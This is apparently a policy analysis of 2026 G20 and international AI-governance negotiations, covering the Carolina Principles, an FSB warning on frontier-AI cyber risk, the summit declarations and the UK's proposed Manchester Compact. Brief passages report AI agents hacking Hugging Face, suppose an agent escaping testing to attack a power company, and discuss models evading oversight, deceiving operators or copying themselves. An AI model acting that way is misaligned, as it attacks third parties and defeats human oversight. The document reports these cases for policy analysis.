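Part II sets out eight aims for moving technologies from laboratory to market. Its main tools are regulatory sandboxes and exemptions from selected rules. For example, a city might let a company run driverless buses on one route and waive a rule that every bus must have a steering wheel. Ministers regard supervised trials as less risky and want officials to consider approving them faster. They also want governments to buy new technologies, so that young companies have a first customer.

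Testing comes up repeatedly in Part II, but its purpose there is to show whether a product works. Ministers mention feasibility, performance and usability. A developer could meet all three aims without checking whether its model can help someone attack a power grid.

Part III, on adoption, has nine aims and contains most of the passages on regulation:

- Apply existing rules for each sector to new technologies, "where appropriate".
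- Focus any new regulation on "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address.
- Prefer standards that set a result and leave companies to choose the method.
- Update rules when new capabilities or evidence show that the old ones no longer fit.
- Consider what people lose when adoption is delayed or does not happen.

The last of these reverses the reasoning that leaders applied to stablecoins in 2020, when they wanted a new product to wait until regulators were ready for it. Ministers in Chapel Hill asked regulators to account for what people lose when a product is delayed. If a reliable cancer-detection tool spends two extra years in review, for example, some patients will die who could have lived. But the principles contain no matching request to estimate the harm a premature release might do.

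### Did governments agree to avoid new regulators?

The published principles contain no call for governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although Business Standard and InfoCom both reported one. The ministers' joint statement, which the G20 (2026) issued the same day, contains no such call either.

The claim probably comes from what the United States wanted before the meeting. A White House official told Reuters that Washington would press members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan. Reporters may have assumed that the final text reflected this aim, or an earlier draft may have included it before other members changed the text.

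A difference in wording elsewhere may be a small sign of such bargaining. Before the meeting, Reuters quoted a principle that governments should "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", a phrase that Gizmodo repeats. The published version uses "focus" instead of "reserve". "Reserve" would rule out new regulation in other cases, while "focus" would allow it but place the emphasis on novel ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the earlier phrase may have come from a summary rather than a draft.

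Kratsios overstated the commitment when he said that countries had agreed to avoid writing entirely new regulations for AI. The aim on novel considerations implies that some new regulation will follow. A government could argue that a model able to break into computer systems by itself is a novel problem that existing law does not address. It could also cite the aim on updating rules when "evolving technical capabilities" outgrow them, because that aim does not limit updates to loosening the rules.

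The text still generally discourages new institutions. A finance ministry that did not want to pay for an AI regulator could cite Part III with some justification. But the text does not stop a government from setting one up or affect bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models and is not a regulator.

### Sovereignty, risk and what is missing

In both texts, ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. South Africa's task force had included a similar reassurance a year earlier. In 2023, leaders had promised to promote both international cooperation and discussions on governing AI. In 2026, ministers only allowed for discussions on governance, though they still supported voluntary cooperation on developing and adopting technology.

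This clause helps to explain how the European Union, which already has a law on AI, could accept a text that the United States presented as a case for fewer rules. Ministers recognised each member's legal framework and asked for flexible application, so the EU did not have to repeal its law. The phrase "where appropriate", which occurs four times in the principles, also allows for both approaches. The EU may consider it appropriate to apply sector rules on top of a general AI law, and the United States to apply them instead of one.

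Risk is mentioned four times in the principles:

- Sandboxes should keep "appropriate risk management".
- Supervised trials carry lower risk.
- Sector regulators understand the risks in their own fields.
- A balance of risks and opportunities should inform standards, but again only "where appropriate".

In the joint statement, ministers also said that policy should protect "our peoples from risks". They did not identify the risks or say who should measure them.

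The Chapel Hill texts contain no mention of frontier models, incident reporting, tests for dangerous capabilities before release, or the loss of human control. The word "safety" occurs once, in a passage about comparing product data to make trade easier. Ministers instead used "secure" and "trustworthy" many times. A secure AI system is hard for outsiders to tamper with, but no outsider had taken over the AI agent that attacked Hugging Face.

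Despite these omissions, the United States was doing more about frontier risks at home than it asked of the G20. InfoCom, again citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the American government was reviewing the most powerful models before release, through voluntary tests. In June it had temporarily barred foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government may have regarded frontier risks as a matter of national security, to handle alone or with chosen partners, and the G20 as a place to open markets.

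### Six pillars, nine objectives and a compact

The principles belong to the first of six "pillars" in the joint statement, and the other five go further into AI:

- Pro-innovation policy frameworks: summarises the Carolina Principles.
- Technology for opportunity and prosperity: governments should test AI in public services such as health care and expand what works.
- Skilled technical workforce development: training, apprenticeships and retraining.
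- Intellectual property policies for AI: how copyright and patents apply to AI.
- AI for standards and standards for AI: using AI to compare technical standards, and standards to support trade.
- Industrial innovation and investment in supply chains: more varied suppliers, fewer barriers to market access.

On copyright, some members require a company to obtain consent before it trains a model on protected works, while others allow exceptions. Ministers mentioned both approaches and left the question to each member's legal process. In the pillar on supply chains, they agreed to identify and address "unnecessary data localization mandates". India, Indonesia and South Africa had refused to join the Osaka Track in 2019 over the same subject, but India could accept this wording because it can call its own mandates necessary.

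In the pillar on standards, ministers affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs through free market competition". Competition works reasonably well for qualities that buyers can judge, such as speed or translation quality, but badly for dangers to other people. A customer may be happy with a model that is also good at writing malicious code, but the victim of an attack using that code has no say in the purchase.

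In the same pillar, ministers encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI". This is the closest they came to supporting the kind of work AISI does, because a government cannot set a limit on a dangerous capability until someone can measure it, though the phrase could equally refer to measuring accuracy or energy use.

Ministers also acknowledged "the G20's previous work on AI, including the G20 AI Principles". Leaders had reaffirmed those principles in Johannesburg, so "acknowledged" was weaker wording. Still, the 2019 principle on robustness, security and safety remains in place, and a later presidency can return to it without negotiating a new one.

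A third document, also from the G20 (2026), sets out nine AI Prosperity Objectives, all concerning skills and work. Governments will seek to promote AI credentials, internships, apprenticeships and age-appropriate teaching for children, and to share information about how AI is changing jobs. One objective encourages industry-funded doctoral programmes that give students access to powerful computers. Developing countries had asked in 2025 for computing power and training, and the objectives at least offer them some of the training.

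Companies and educational, scientific and research institutions support the objectives by voluntarily joining the AI Prosperity Compact. The published objectives do not specify what participants must contribute. The compact has little in common with the Manchester Compact that the United Kingdom wants, which would be an agreement among leaders on AI safety.

### Who "all 20" were

Lutnick announced that all the G20 nations had endorsed the principles, and InfoCom wrote of "all 20 members". The G20 has 21 members, counting the European Union and the African Union, so the claim is accurate only if it means every member except South Africa.

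The ministers worded their texts more carefully, calling themselves in all three the "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill". The British government published the joint statement two days later, as *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026), and described it as agreed by the ministers "who met in North Carolina". None of the texts lists the governments that supported it. The African Union's support would not count as South Africa's, because South Africa belongs to the union but did not authorise it to speak for South Africa in the G20.

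South Africa had relied on a similar idea of consensus in November 2025, when leaders adopted the Johannesburg declaration without the United States. The Trump administration objected at the time, but less than a year later it presented agreement among those present as agreement by the G20. However, the United States had chosen to stay away from Johannesburg, whereas South Africa was not invited to Chapel Hill.

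This could matter to the United Kingdom. If it readmits South Africa in 2027 and bases an AI text on the Carolina Principles, it will be asking South Africa to accept principles that South Africa had no part in writing.

### A warning in the Finance Track

The Finance Track received a much darker account of AI in the same week. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* on 28 August that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly fall and that frontier AI posed new dangers (Bailey, 2026). He considered frontier AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the financial system.

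According to InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026), his reasoning starts with the speed, scale and cost of attacks. A frontier model can find weaknesses in software faster and more cheaply than people can. Many banks depend on the same few technology companies, so one weakness may expose dozens of banks at once. Trouble can also spread between countries because their banks owe each other money and share payment systems.

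Faster defence also creates problems. A bank that has to install security updates daily instead of monthly has less time to check each one and may break its own systems. This was among regulators' worries, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*.

Bailey asked firms to "prepare for more severe scenarios involving simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) includes the letter's passage on "bare metal" recovery, which means rebuilding a system on empty machines. A bank would need this if an attacker had corrupted everything on its old machines.

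He then went beyond finance, writing that many countries have no protocols for the development, release and use of advanced models, and that safe release "on a global basis" should be a priority. In its announcement of the letter, the Financial Stability Board called on authorities to take "appropriate steps to support safe and responsible model release and deployment", which no G20 ministers had asked for in an agreed text.

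The FSB can do little about this alone. Its member financial authorities can order a bank to improve its backups, but they generally have no power over a company that trains AI models. Bailey could tell ministers about the gap, but other parts of government would have to fill it.

Finance ministers met in Asheville, also in North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September. They supported investment in AI and called for responsible innovation, financial stability and stronger action against crime that uses technology, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026). GRIP's *G20 closes with Chair's statement backing clearer digital asset rules* (2026) lists the main subjects as growth, trade imbalances, financial literacy, government debt, digital assets and the financial sector. Neither source mentions a commitment on how developers should release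 frontier models.

Even this text was only a chair's statement, and China dissented from it. The dispute was about "nonmarket policies", apparently a reference to Chinese overproduction, according to a Jiji Press report in Adnkronos' *G20 Finance Heads Urge End to Imbalance-Fueling Nonmarket Policies* (2026). Cardinal & Pine's *Here's what happened at the G20 talks in Asheville* (2026) reports that European unease over Russia also troubled the meeting. On 1 September China rejected an American text that criticised its economic policy, but by that afternoon it had accepted another, on technology, that committed it to nothing difficult.

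The FSB has continued its work on AI in finance. It is examining how financial firms can safely use frontier models to defend themselves and how they can recover from severe disruption. In October Bailey set out further work on AI and stablecoins (Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*). This could help banks prepare better, which would reduce the damage from an attack but would not make the models less capable of carrying one out.

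### What leaders were due to adopt in Miami

The United States planned to present the Carolina Principles to leaders for formal adoption at the Miami summit on 14–15 December. As of 4 December, the summit had not taken place.

In the interview with the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported by RIA Novosti, the Russian ambassador, Berdyev, said the draft declaration was by then in an "advanced form", but members still disagreed about trade. Izvestia wrote that the United States wanted the text to legitimise some of its trade restrictions. Another Russian agency, Novy Den, reported that negotiators had scheduled a final round for 11 and 12 December. It quoted an analyst at the Valdai Club, a Russian think tank, who doubted that the United States could persuade the others to rewrite the WTO rule on treating all trading partners equally. These are Russian accounts of a dispute in which Russia takes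 part, and none mentions a disagreement about AI.

The absences were likely to continue at the summit. South Africa had no invitation, and Trump said on 4 December that he did not expect Vladimir Putin to come, though Russia would send someone senior.

If leaders agree on a declaration, the verb they use for the principles will show how strongly they support them. Endorsing the principles would go further than leaders did in 2019, when they only welcomed the G20 AI Principles, and would give governments that oppose AI safety rules a stronger text to quote in 2027. If the dispute over trade prevents a declaration, Trump could still praise the principles in a chair's statement, but they would remain the ministerial text agreed at Chapel Hill.

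## 2023 to 2026: what G20 members accepted and refused on AI safety in other forums

Most G20 members have signed stronger statements on AI safety in other forums than any the G20 has issued. Sixteen of them, including the United States and China, agreed in 2023 that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm and that their developers should test them. Support has since weakened. China did not sign the next, more specific text, and the US administration that took office in 2025 opposes international regulation of AI. In autumn 2026 the US and Chinese governments began to discuss AI incidents and human control, but they have published little about what they agreed.

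### Bletchley and Seoul

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. Argentina, Mexico, Russia, South Africa and the African Union were the only G20 members that did not sign, and the British government had not invited Russia.

The signatories said frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They mentioned cyberattacks, biotechnology and the difficulty of controlling systems that do not act as people intend. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. But they did not decide who should check a developer's test results, or whether a bad result should stop a release.

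On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU discussed testing. It included the United States and Japan but not China, India or Brazil. The British government chose who attended, so China's absence is not evidence that it opposed testing. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, then issued a chair's statement under which governments would help to test frontier models before and after release.

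China had set out its position two weeks earlier, in its Global AI Governance Initiative. It wanted AI to remain under human control at all times and proposed a testing system based on risk levels. At Bletchley its vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, stressed that all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI.

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. Their examples included a model that helps non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission. They also supported outside evaluation of models that could pose severe risks.

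Fifteen G20 members signed the Seoul ministers' statement. Mexico signed for the first time, while Brazil and China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not. China attended but does not appear to have explained publicly why it did not sign. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, did join 15 other companies in promising not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

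The Seoul summit also led to a network of government bodies that study and test AI. Eight G20 members were among its ten founders in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network gave their experts a way to compare testing methods, but it did not include China, the only other country with many frontier developers.

### Paris and New Delhi

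France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave safety less prominence. The main text was about inclusion and sustainability. It listed "safe" among the qualities AI should have and praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety. By Kirton's count, 62 countries, the EU and the African Union signed it. China, India, Brazil and South Africa were among them, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

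The two governments that refused gave almost opposite reasons. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI rather than its safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Because a government can refuse to sign a text that it finds too weak, a list of signatories is a poor guide to who takes safety seriously.

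India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, and this time the United States, China and the United Kingdom all signed. The declaration relied on voluntary, industry-led measures and promoted the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. It did not include the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had promised to develop. Most of the declaration was about spreading the benefits of AI, India's aim for the summit.

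Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but he evidently saw no contradiction in signing a voluntary declaration. His government had also accepted a G7 statement on AI and prosperity in 2025, and it later wrote the Carolina Principles. It seems willing to sign AI texts that are non-binding, favour innovation and give no international body authority over American companies. It is harder to tell whether it would sign one that concentrates on dangers, because nobody has offered it such a text since it took office.

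### The G7's code of conduct

The most detailed safety text that any group of G20 members has accepted comes from the G7. At Hiroshima in May 2023, G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a process on generative AI with the OECD. They wanted trustworthy AI "in line with our shared democratic values", as quoted by Kirton. In October they published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

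The code contains 11 actions, and several are much more specific than anything in the G20 AI Principles:

- Test systems before and after release, using both internal and independent external testers.
- Share information about incidents with other developers, governments and researchers.
- Help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate.

Under the code, developers should look for risks such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Since 2025 the OECD has collected voluntary reports from companies on how they apply the code. The companies write these reports themselves, so the reports show how developers describe their own testing.

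All seven countries and the EU are in the G20. Other G20 members, including Argentina, Australia and South Korea, have backed the process since 2024 through a "friends group". China and Russia have not. The reference to democratic values may put them off, although both accepted the same phrase in the G20's text in 2019. A larger problem is probably that the G7, to which neither belongs, wrote the code. A British negotiator could more easily propose individual actions from the code, such as external testing, than ask China to endorse all of it.

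The G7 may also do less to promote the code in 2027, when, according to Kirton, the United States is due to chair the group. The Trump administration has shown more interest in the rewards of AI than in its risks.

### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss it. Neither body covers military AI or can make rules.

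The United States nevertheless objected to the panel. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, Newsday reported. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 countries did not vote. The American representative argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and that the UN should not dictate AI governance.

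Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries that includes Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Uruguay's representative regretted that anyone had called a vote, according to the United Nations record. She said the bloc had consistently wanted "comprehensive international frameworks" that give developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance.

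The panel's members serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair it. In a preliminary report, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, according to a UN press release carried by EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the panel also warned that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act.

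Governments considered these findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his four priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Human oversight of AI systems was one of the meeting's themes. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the meeting ended with a call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of governance, but mentions no commitment on testing or incident reporting.

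The UN had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Most groups that took part, such as companies and researchers, ranked safety first. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The published summary does not break the responses down by country, so it does not show what each G20 government wanted. But the governments' overall ranking fits the priorities that India, Brazil and South Africa chose when they chaired the G20.

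Building countries' capacity in AI can also improve safety. Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, told the meeting that developing countries generally lack the means to evaluate AI systems, audit their safety and help write standards, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026). A health ministry in a poorer country may have to accept a foreign company's word that the company's diagnostic software is safe. Training the ministry's staff to test the software would serve both aims, though it would do little to reduce the risk from a frontier model that can plan a cyberattack.

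The Global Dialogue is due to meet again in New York in May 2027, six months before the British summit. A government that prefers the UN could argue then that the G20 does not need a separate text. The argument against waiting for the UN is that its 193 members will struggle to agree on anything precise. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that finding agreement among them was "almost impossible", Stokel-Walker reported.

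### An incident channel between Washington and Beijing

After President Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The next exchange was due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

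*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the US and China both confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. A Chinese spokesperson said Beijing respected the American choice of words, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. China's account of the talks put more weight on prevention. In that account, Xi proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

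The channel could help in an emergency. If an AI agent that an American company was testing escaped and started attacking a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack by the US government, and a quick message could correct the mistake. However, the White House announcement did not define an incident or commit either side to report one. Developers in the two countries have no new duty to tell their own governments what went wrong, and the other G20 members have no access to the channel.

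Trump and Xi also seem to have wanted different things. Al Bayan reported that Trump told reporters China hoped to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead, and that the two leaders had not spent much time on the subject. According to CBS News, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His distrust matters for any testing agreement because a government that believes its rival wants to slow it down will probably suspect a rule that delays releases.

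Trump and Xi did promise to support each other as hosts of the G20 and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summits, respectively, according to the White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). That gives China a reason not to obstruct the Miami G20 summit in December, but the promise does not extend to the British presidency in 2027.

### Shenzhen: an agreement without a text

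Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during the APEC summit. The next day Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

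VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese account is more general. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions. Shortly after the meeting, the United States had not published its own account, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

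Bessent's description leaves the extent of the agreement unclear, because he referred once to "any" military decision and elsewhere only to "major" operations. Under the narrower version, a general who approved an air campaign could leave software to choose each target. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

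The details matter because both armed forces have reasons to hand more decisions to AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to act faster than its adversaries. He argued that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations.

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the agreement in their published accounts. The 2026 understanding would cover far more weapons, if Bessent described it correctly. A British official drafting a G20 text could quote the 2024 wording to both governments, but could cite only a television interview for the 2026 understanding.

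Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safety mechanisms for SI, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. When the interviewer asked what those would be, he replied that they had not gone into definitions. Both leaders can support undefined guardrails because neither yet knows what they would require him to do.

They had also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three issued a joint declaration repeating that nobody can win a nuclear war. The declaration also covered oil supplies, UN reform and the International Criminal Court, but the same report mentions no passage on AI. The three presidents could have included a written commitment to human control in the declaration if they had wanted one.

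### Trump's speech to APEC

In his speech at the APEC summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and told leaders that "we have to be careful", VOA reported. He also promised not to let such regulation happen, according to longer extracts in Interfax-Ukraine.

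Trump did not define "globalist regulation". The term would clearly cover a treaty that created an international regulator, but it might not cover a voluntary G20 declaration, since his officials had signed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi nine months earlier. He can consistently support minimal guardrails and oppose global rules if he means that governments should act at home or make deals directly with each other. In that case, he might accept an incident channel with China but refuse one for all G20 members.

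### Where the main members stand

The American position has changed more than any other since 2023. Under Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts and sponsored a UN resolution on safe AI. The Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead and regards international bodies as a threat to that lead. According to The Straits Times, Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between competing with China and keeping people involved in military decisions. His government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met.

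China presents AI governance as a question of equality among states as well as safety. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for people-centred development, help for poorer countries and a World AI Cooperation Organisation, while supporting the UN's own process. 24 Chasa's *Китай проведе брифинг в ООН по Световната конференция за ИИ* (2026) reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, later briefed representatives of more than 70 countries and organisations, who backed the new body. That account comes from Chinese state media, so the support may have been less uniform than reported. China first proposed the organisation in 2025 and wants it in Shanghai. Hosting it would give China influence, which is one reason for the United States to stay out.

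The European Union wants binding rules and has already adopted them. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Kirton describes the approach as "ethics first" and notes that the EU moved in November 2025 to delay further parts of the law. A summit request for testing and incident reports would require little change by the EU, because its law already goes further. The EU would be more likely to object to wording that weakened those duties.

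India, Brazil and South Africa share some aims for AI but differ on safety. India has signed every main text in the summit series, from Bletchley to New Delhi. In November 2025 its government published guidelines that rely mostly on existing law and propose a national database of AI incidents. Brazil signed at Bletchley and Paris but not in Seoul, and its Senate has passed a bill that would require reports of serious incidents. South Africa joined the series later, and its G20 presidency dealt more with inequality and access than with safety. All three belong to BRICS, whose leaders said in 2025 that the UN should be at the centre of global AI governance.

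Russia has taken little part in these forums. Putin has complained that Western AI models are biased towards a Western view of the world, and wants Russia to build its own. Like China, Russia prefers the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and it supported the BRICS statement. In December 2024 it voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, arguing that existing law is enough. The United States has also long opposed a new treaty on such weapons. Russia's positions do not show how it would respond to a voluntary text on civilian frontier models, and it has given no clear public answer.

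The table shows what members have accepted, proposed or refused on five elements of AI safety. It leaves out the United Kingdom and the African Union, whose main commitment in these forums, the Paris statement, covers none of the five in detail. It also omits the G20's 2023 declaration, in which every member named human oversight as an issue to address. "G7 code" means a member adopted or supports the Hiroshima code. A blank cell does not mean a member is opposed.

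| Member | Human control | Incident reporting | Independent testing | Shared technical standards | Standing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Military decisions, by Bessent's account (2026) | G7 code (2023); channel with China (2026) | G7 code (2023) and Seoul (2024), both under Biden | G7 code (2023) | Voted against the UN panel (2026) |
| China | Its own initiative (2023); Xi in Shenzhen (2026) | Channel with the United States (2026) | Wants testing by level of risk (2023), without specifying outside testers | Wants standards based on broad consensus (2023) | Proposes a world AI organisation; voted for the UN panel |
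| European Union | AI Act, for high-risk uses | AI Act; G7 code | G7 code; Seoul | G7 code | Founding member of the testing network (2024) |
| India | Seoul | Proposes a national database (2025) | Seoul | | Supported the UN panel through the Group of 77 |
| Brazil | Bletchley (2023), as a risk | Senate bill (2024) | | | Supported the UN panel through the Group of 77 |
| South Africa | | | | | Supported the UN panel through the Group of 77 |
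| Russia | | | | | Voted for the UN panel |
| Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea | Seoul | G7 code | G7 code; Seoul | G7 code | Founding members of the testing network (2024) |
| Indonesia, Saudi Arabia | Seoul | | Seoul | | Supported the UN panel through the Group of 77 |
| Mexico, Türkiye | Seoul | | Seoul | | |
| Argentina | | G7 code | G7 code | G7 code | Supported the UN panel through the Group of 77 |

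## September to December 2026: the United Kingdom proposes a Manchester Compact

The British plan for a Manchester Compact took shape in the autumn of 2026, a year before G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to make AI central to the UK's G20 presidency. On 30 November he proposed four safeguards: human control, transparency, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. These go well beyond anything the G20 has agreed on frontier AI, but each is still a one-sentence aim, and the UK has no general AI law to put them into effect at home.

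### From growth to AI

Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, confirmed on 22 November 2025 that the United Kingdom would host the G20. The UK government's announcement, *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*, promised a summit on stable growth, fair trade and investment, and did not mention AI. It cited the $1 trillion that countries pledged at the 2009 London summit to steady the world economy, but not the creation of the FSB. Starmer wanted the G20 to "double down on our core mission: driving growth", much as the United States did when it took over the presidency.

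Burnham did not take office with a plan for AI safety either. Shortly before he became prime minister in July 2026, *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, by the journalist Rowland Manthorpe, reported that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself. The new government set up an AI taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, but the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* says its purpose was to boost growth, strengthen public services and create opportunities around the country.

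AI safety became harder to ignore over the summer. In June the United States cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, and in July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary promises from developers were still enough and what rules required companies to report such incidents.

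Later that month the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report in Parliament after Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI posing a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but "also could be the source of solutions to keeping us safer", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

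The report about Anthropic exposed a particular problem for the United Kingdom, which has one of the world's leading institutes for testing frontier models but no legal right to test them. Most of the developers are American, and even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to an American company. An international agreement on independent testing would therefore serve the United Kingdom's own interests as well as the general interest.

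### The speech at the United Nations

Burnham announced his plan at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He said the United Kingdom would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. These would give governments the transparency and access they needed to prepare for AI and make sure companies developed it safely.

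ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that in the speech Burnham called his country an honest broker in a divided world and said elected governments should make the main decisions about AI. He compared AI with the first industrial revolution, which began in the north of England and brought workers great suffering before their lives improved. He also announced an alliance with the United States on using AI to protect critical infrastructure, which may have reassured the US government that his G20 plan was not directed against it.

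He modelled his method on the small working groups that the G20 set up in 2008 on the financial crisis. He said they had "worked" because they produced principles that each country then implemented. The comparison suits a country that wants an agreement without a new global regulator, since the G20 left financial rules to national authorities.

### The evidence of 30 November

Ten weeks later Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister several times a year. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) summarises what he announced. He named the proposed agreement, set out the four safeguards and created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

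The subject had become more urgent the previous week, when hackers forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, because a skilled person's attack can leave traces similar to those of an AI-assisted one.

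CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since July. He also accepted that the world needed to move faster than November 2027. That leaves a gap in his plan, because leaders are not due to adopt the compact, his main proposal, until then.

### What AISI told the prime minister

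Much of Burnham's case came from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a four-page letter that AISI's directors wrote on 29 November and Downing Street published the next day. The letter is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more capable system, which then develops the next one, with little or no human involvement.

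The directors said this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence the techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. These passages appear in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

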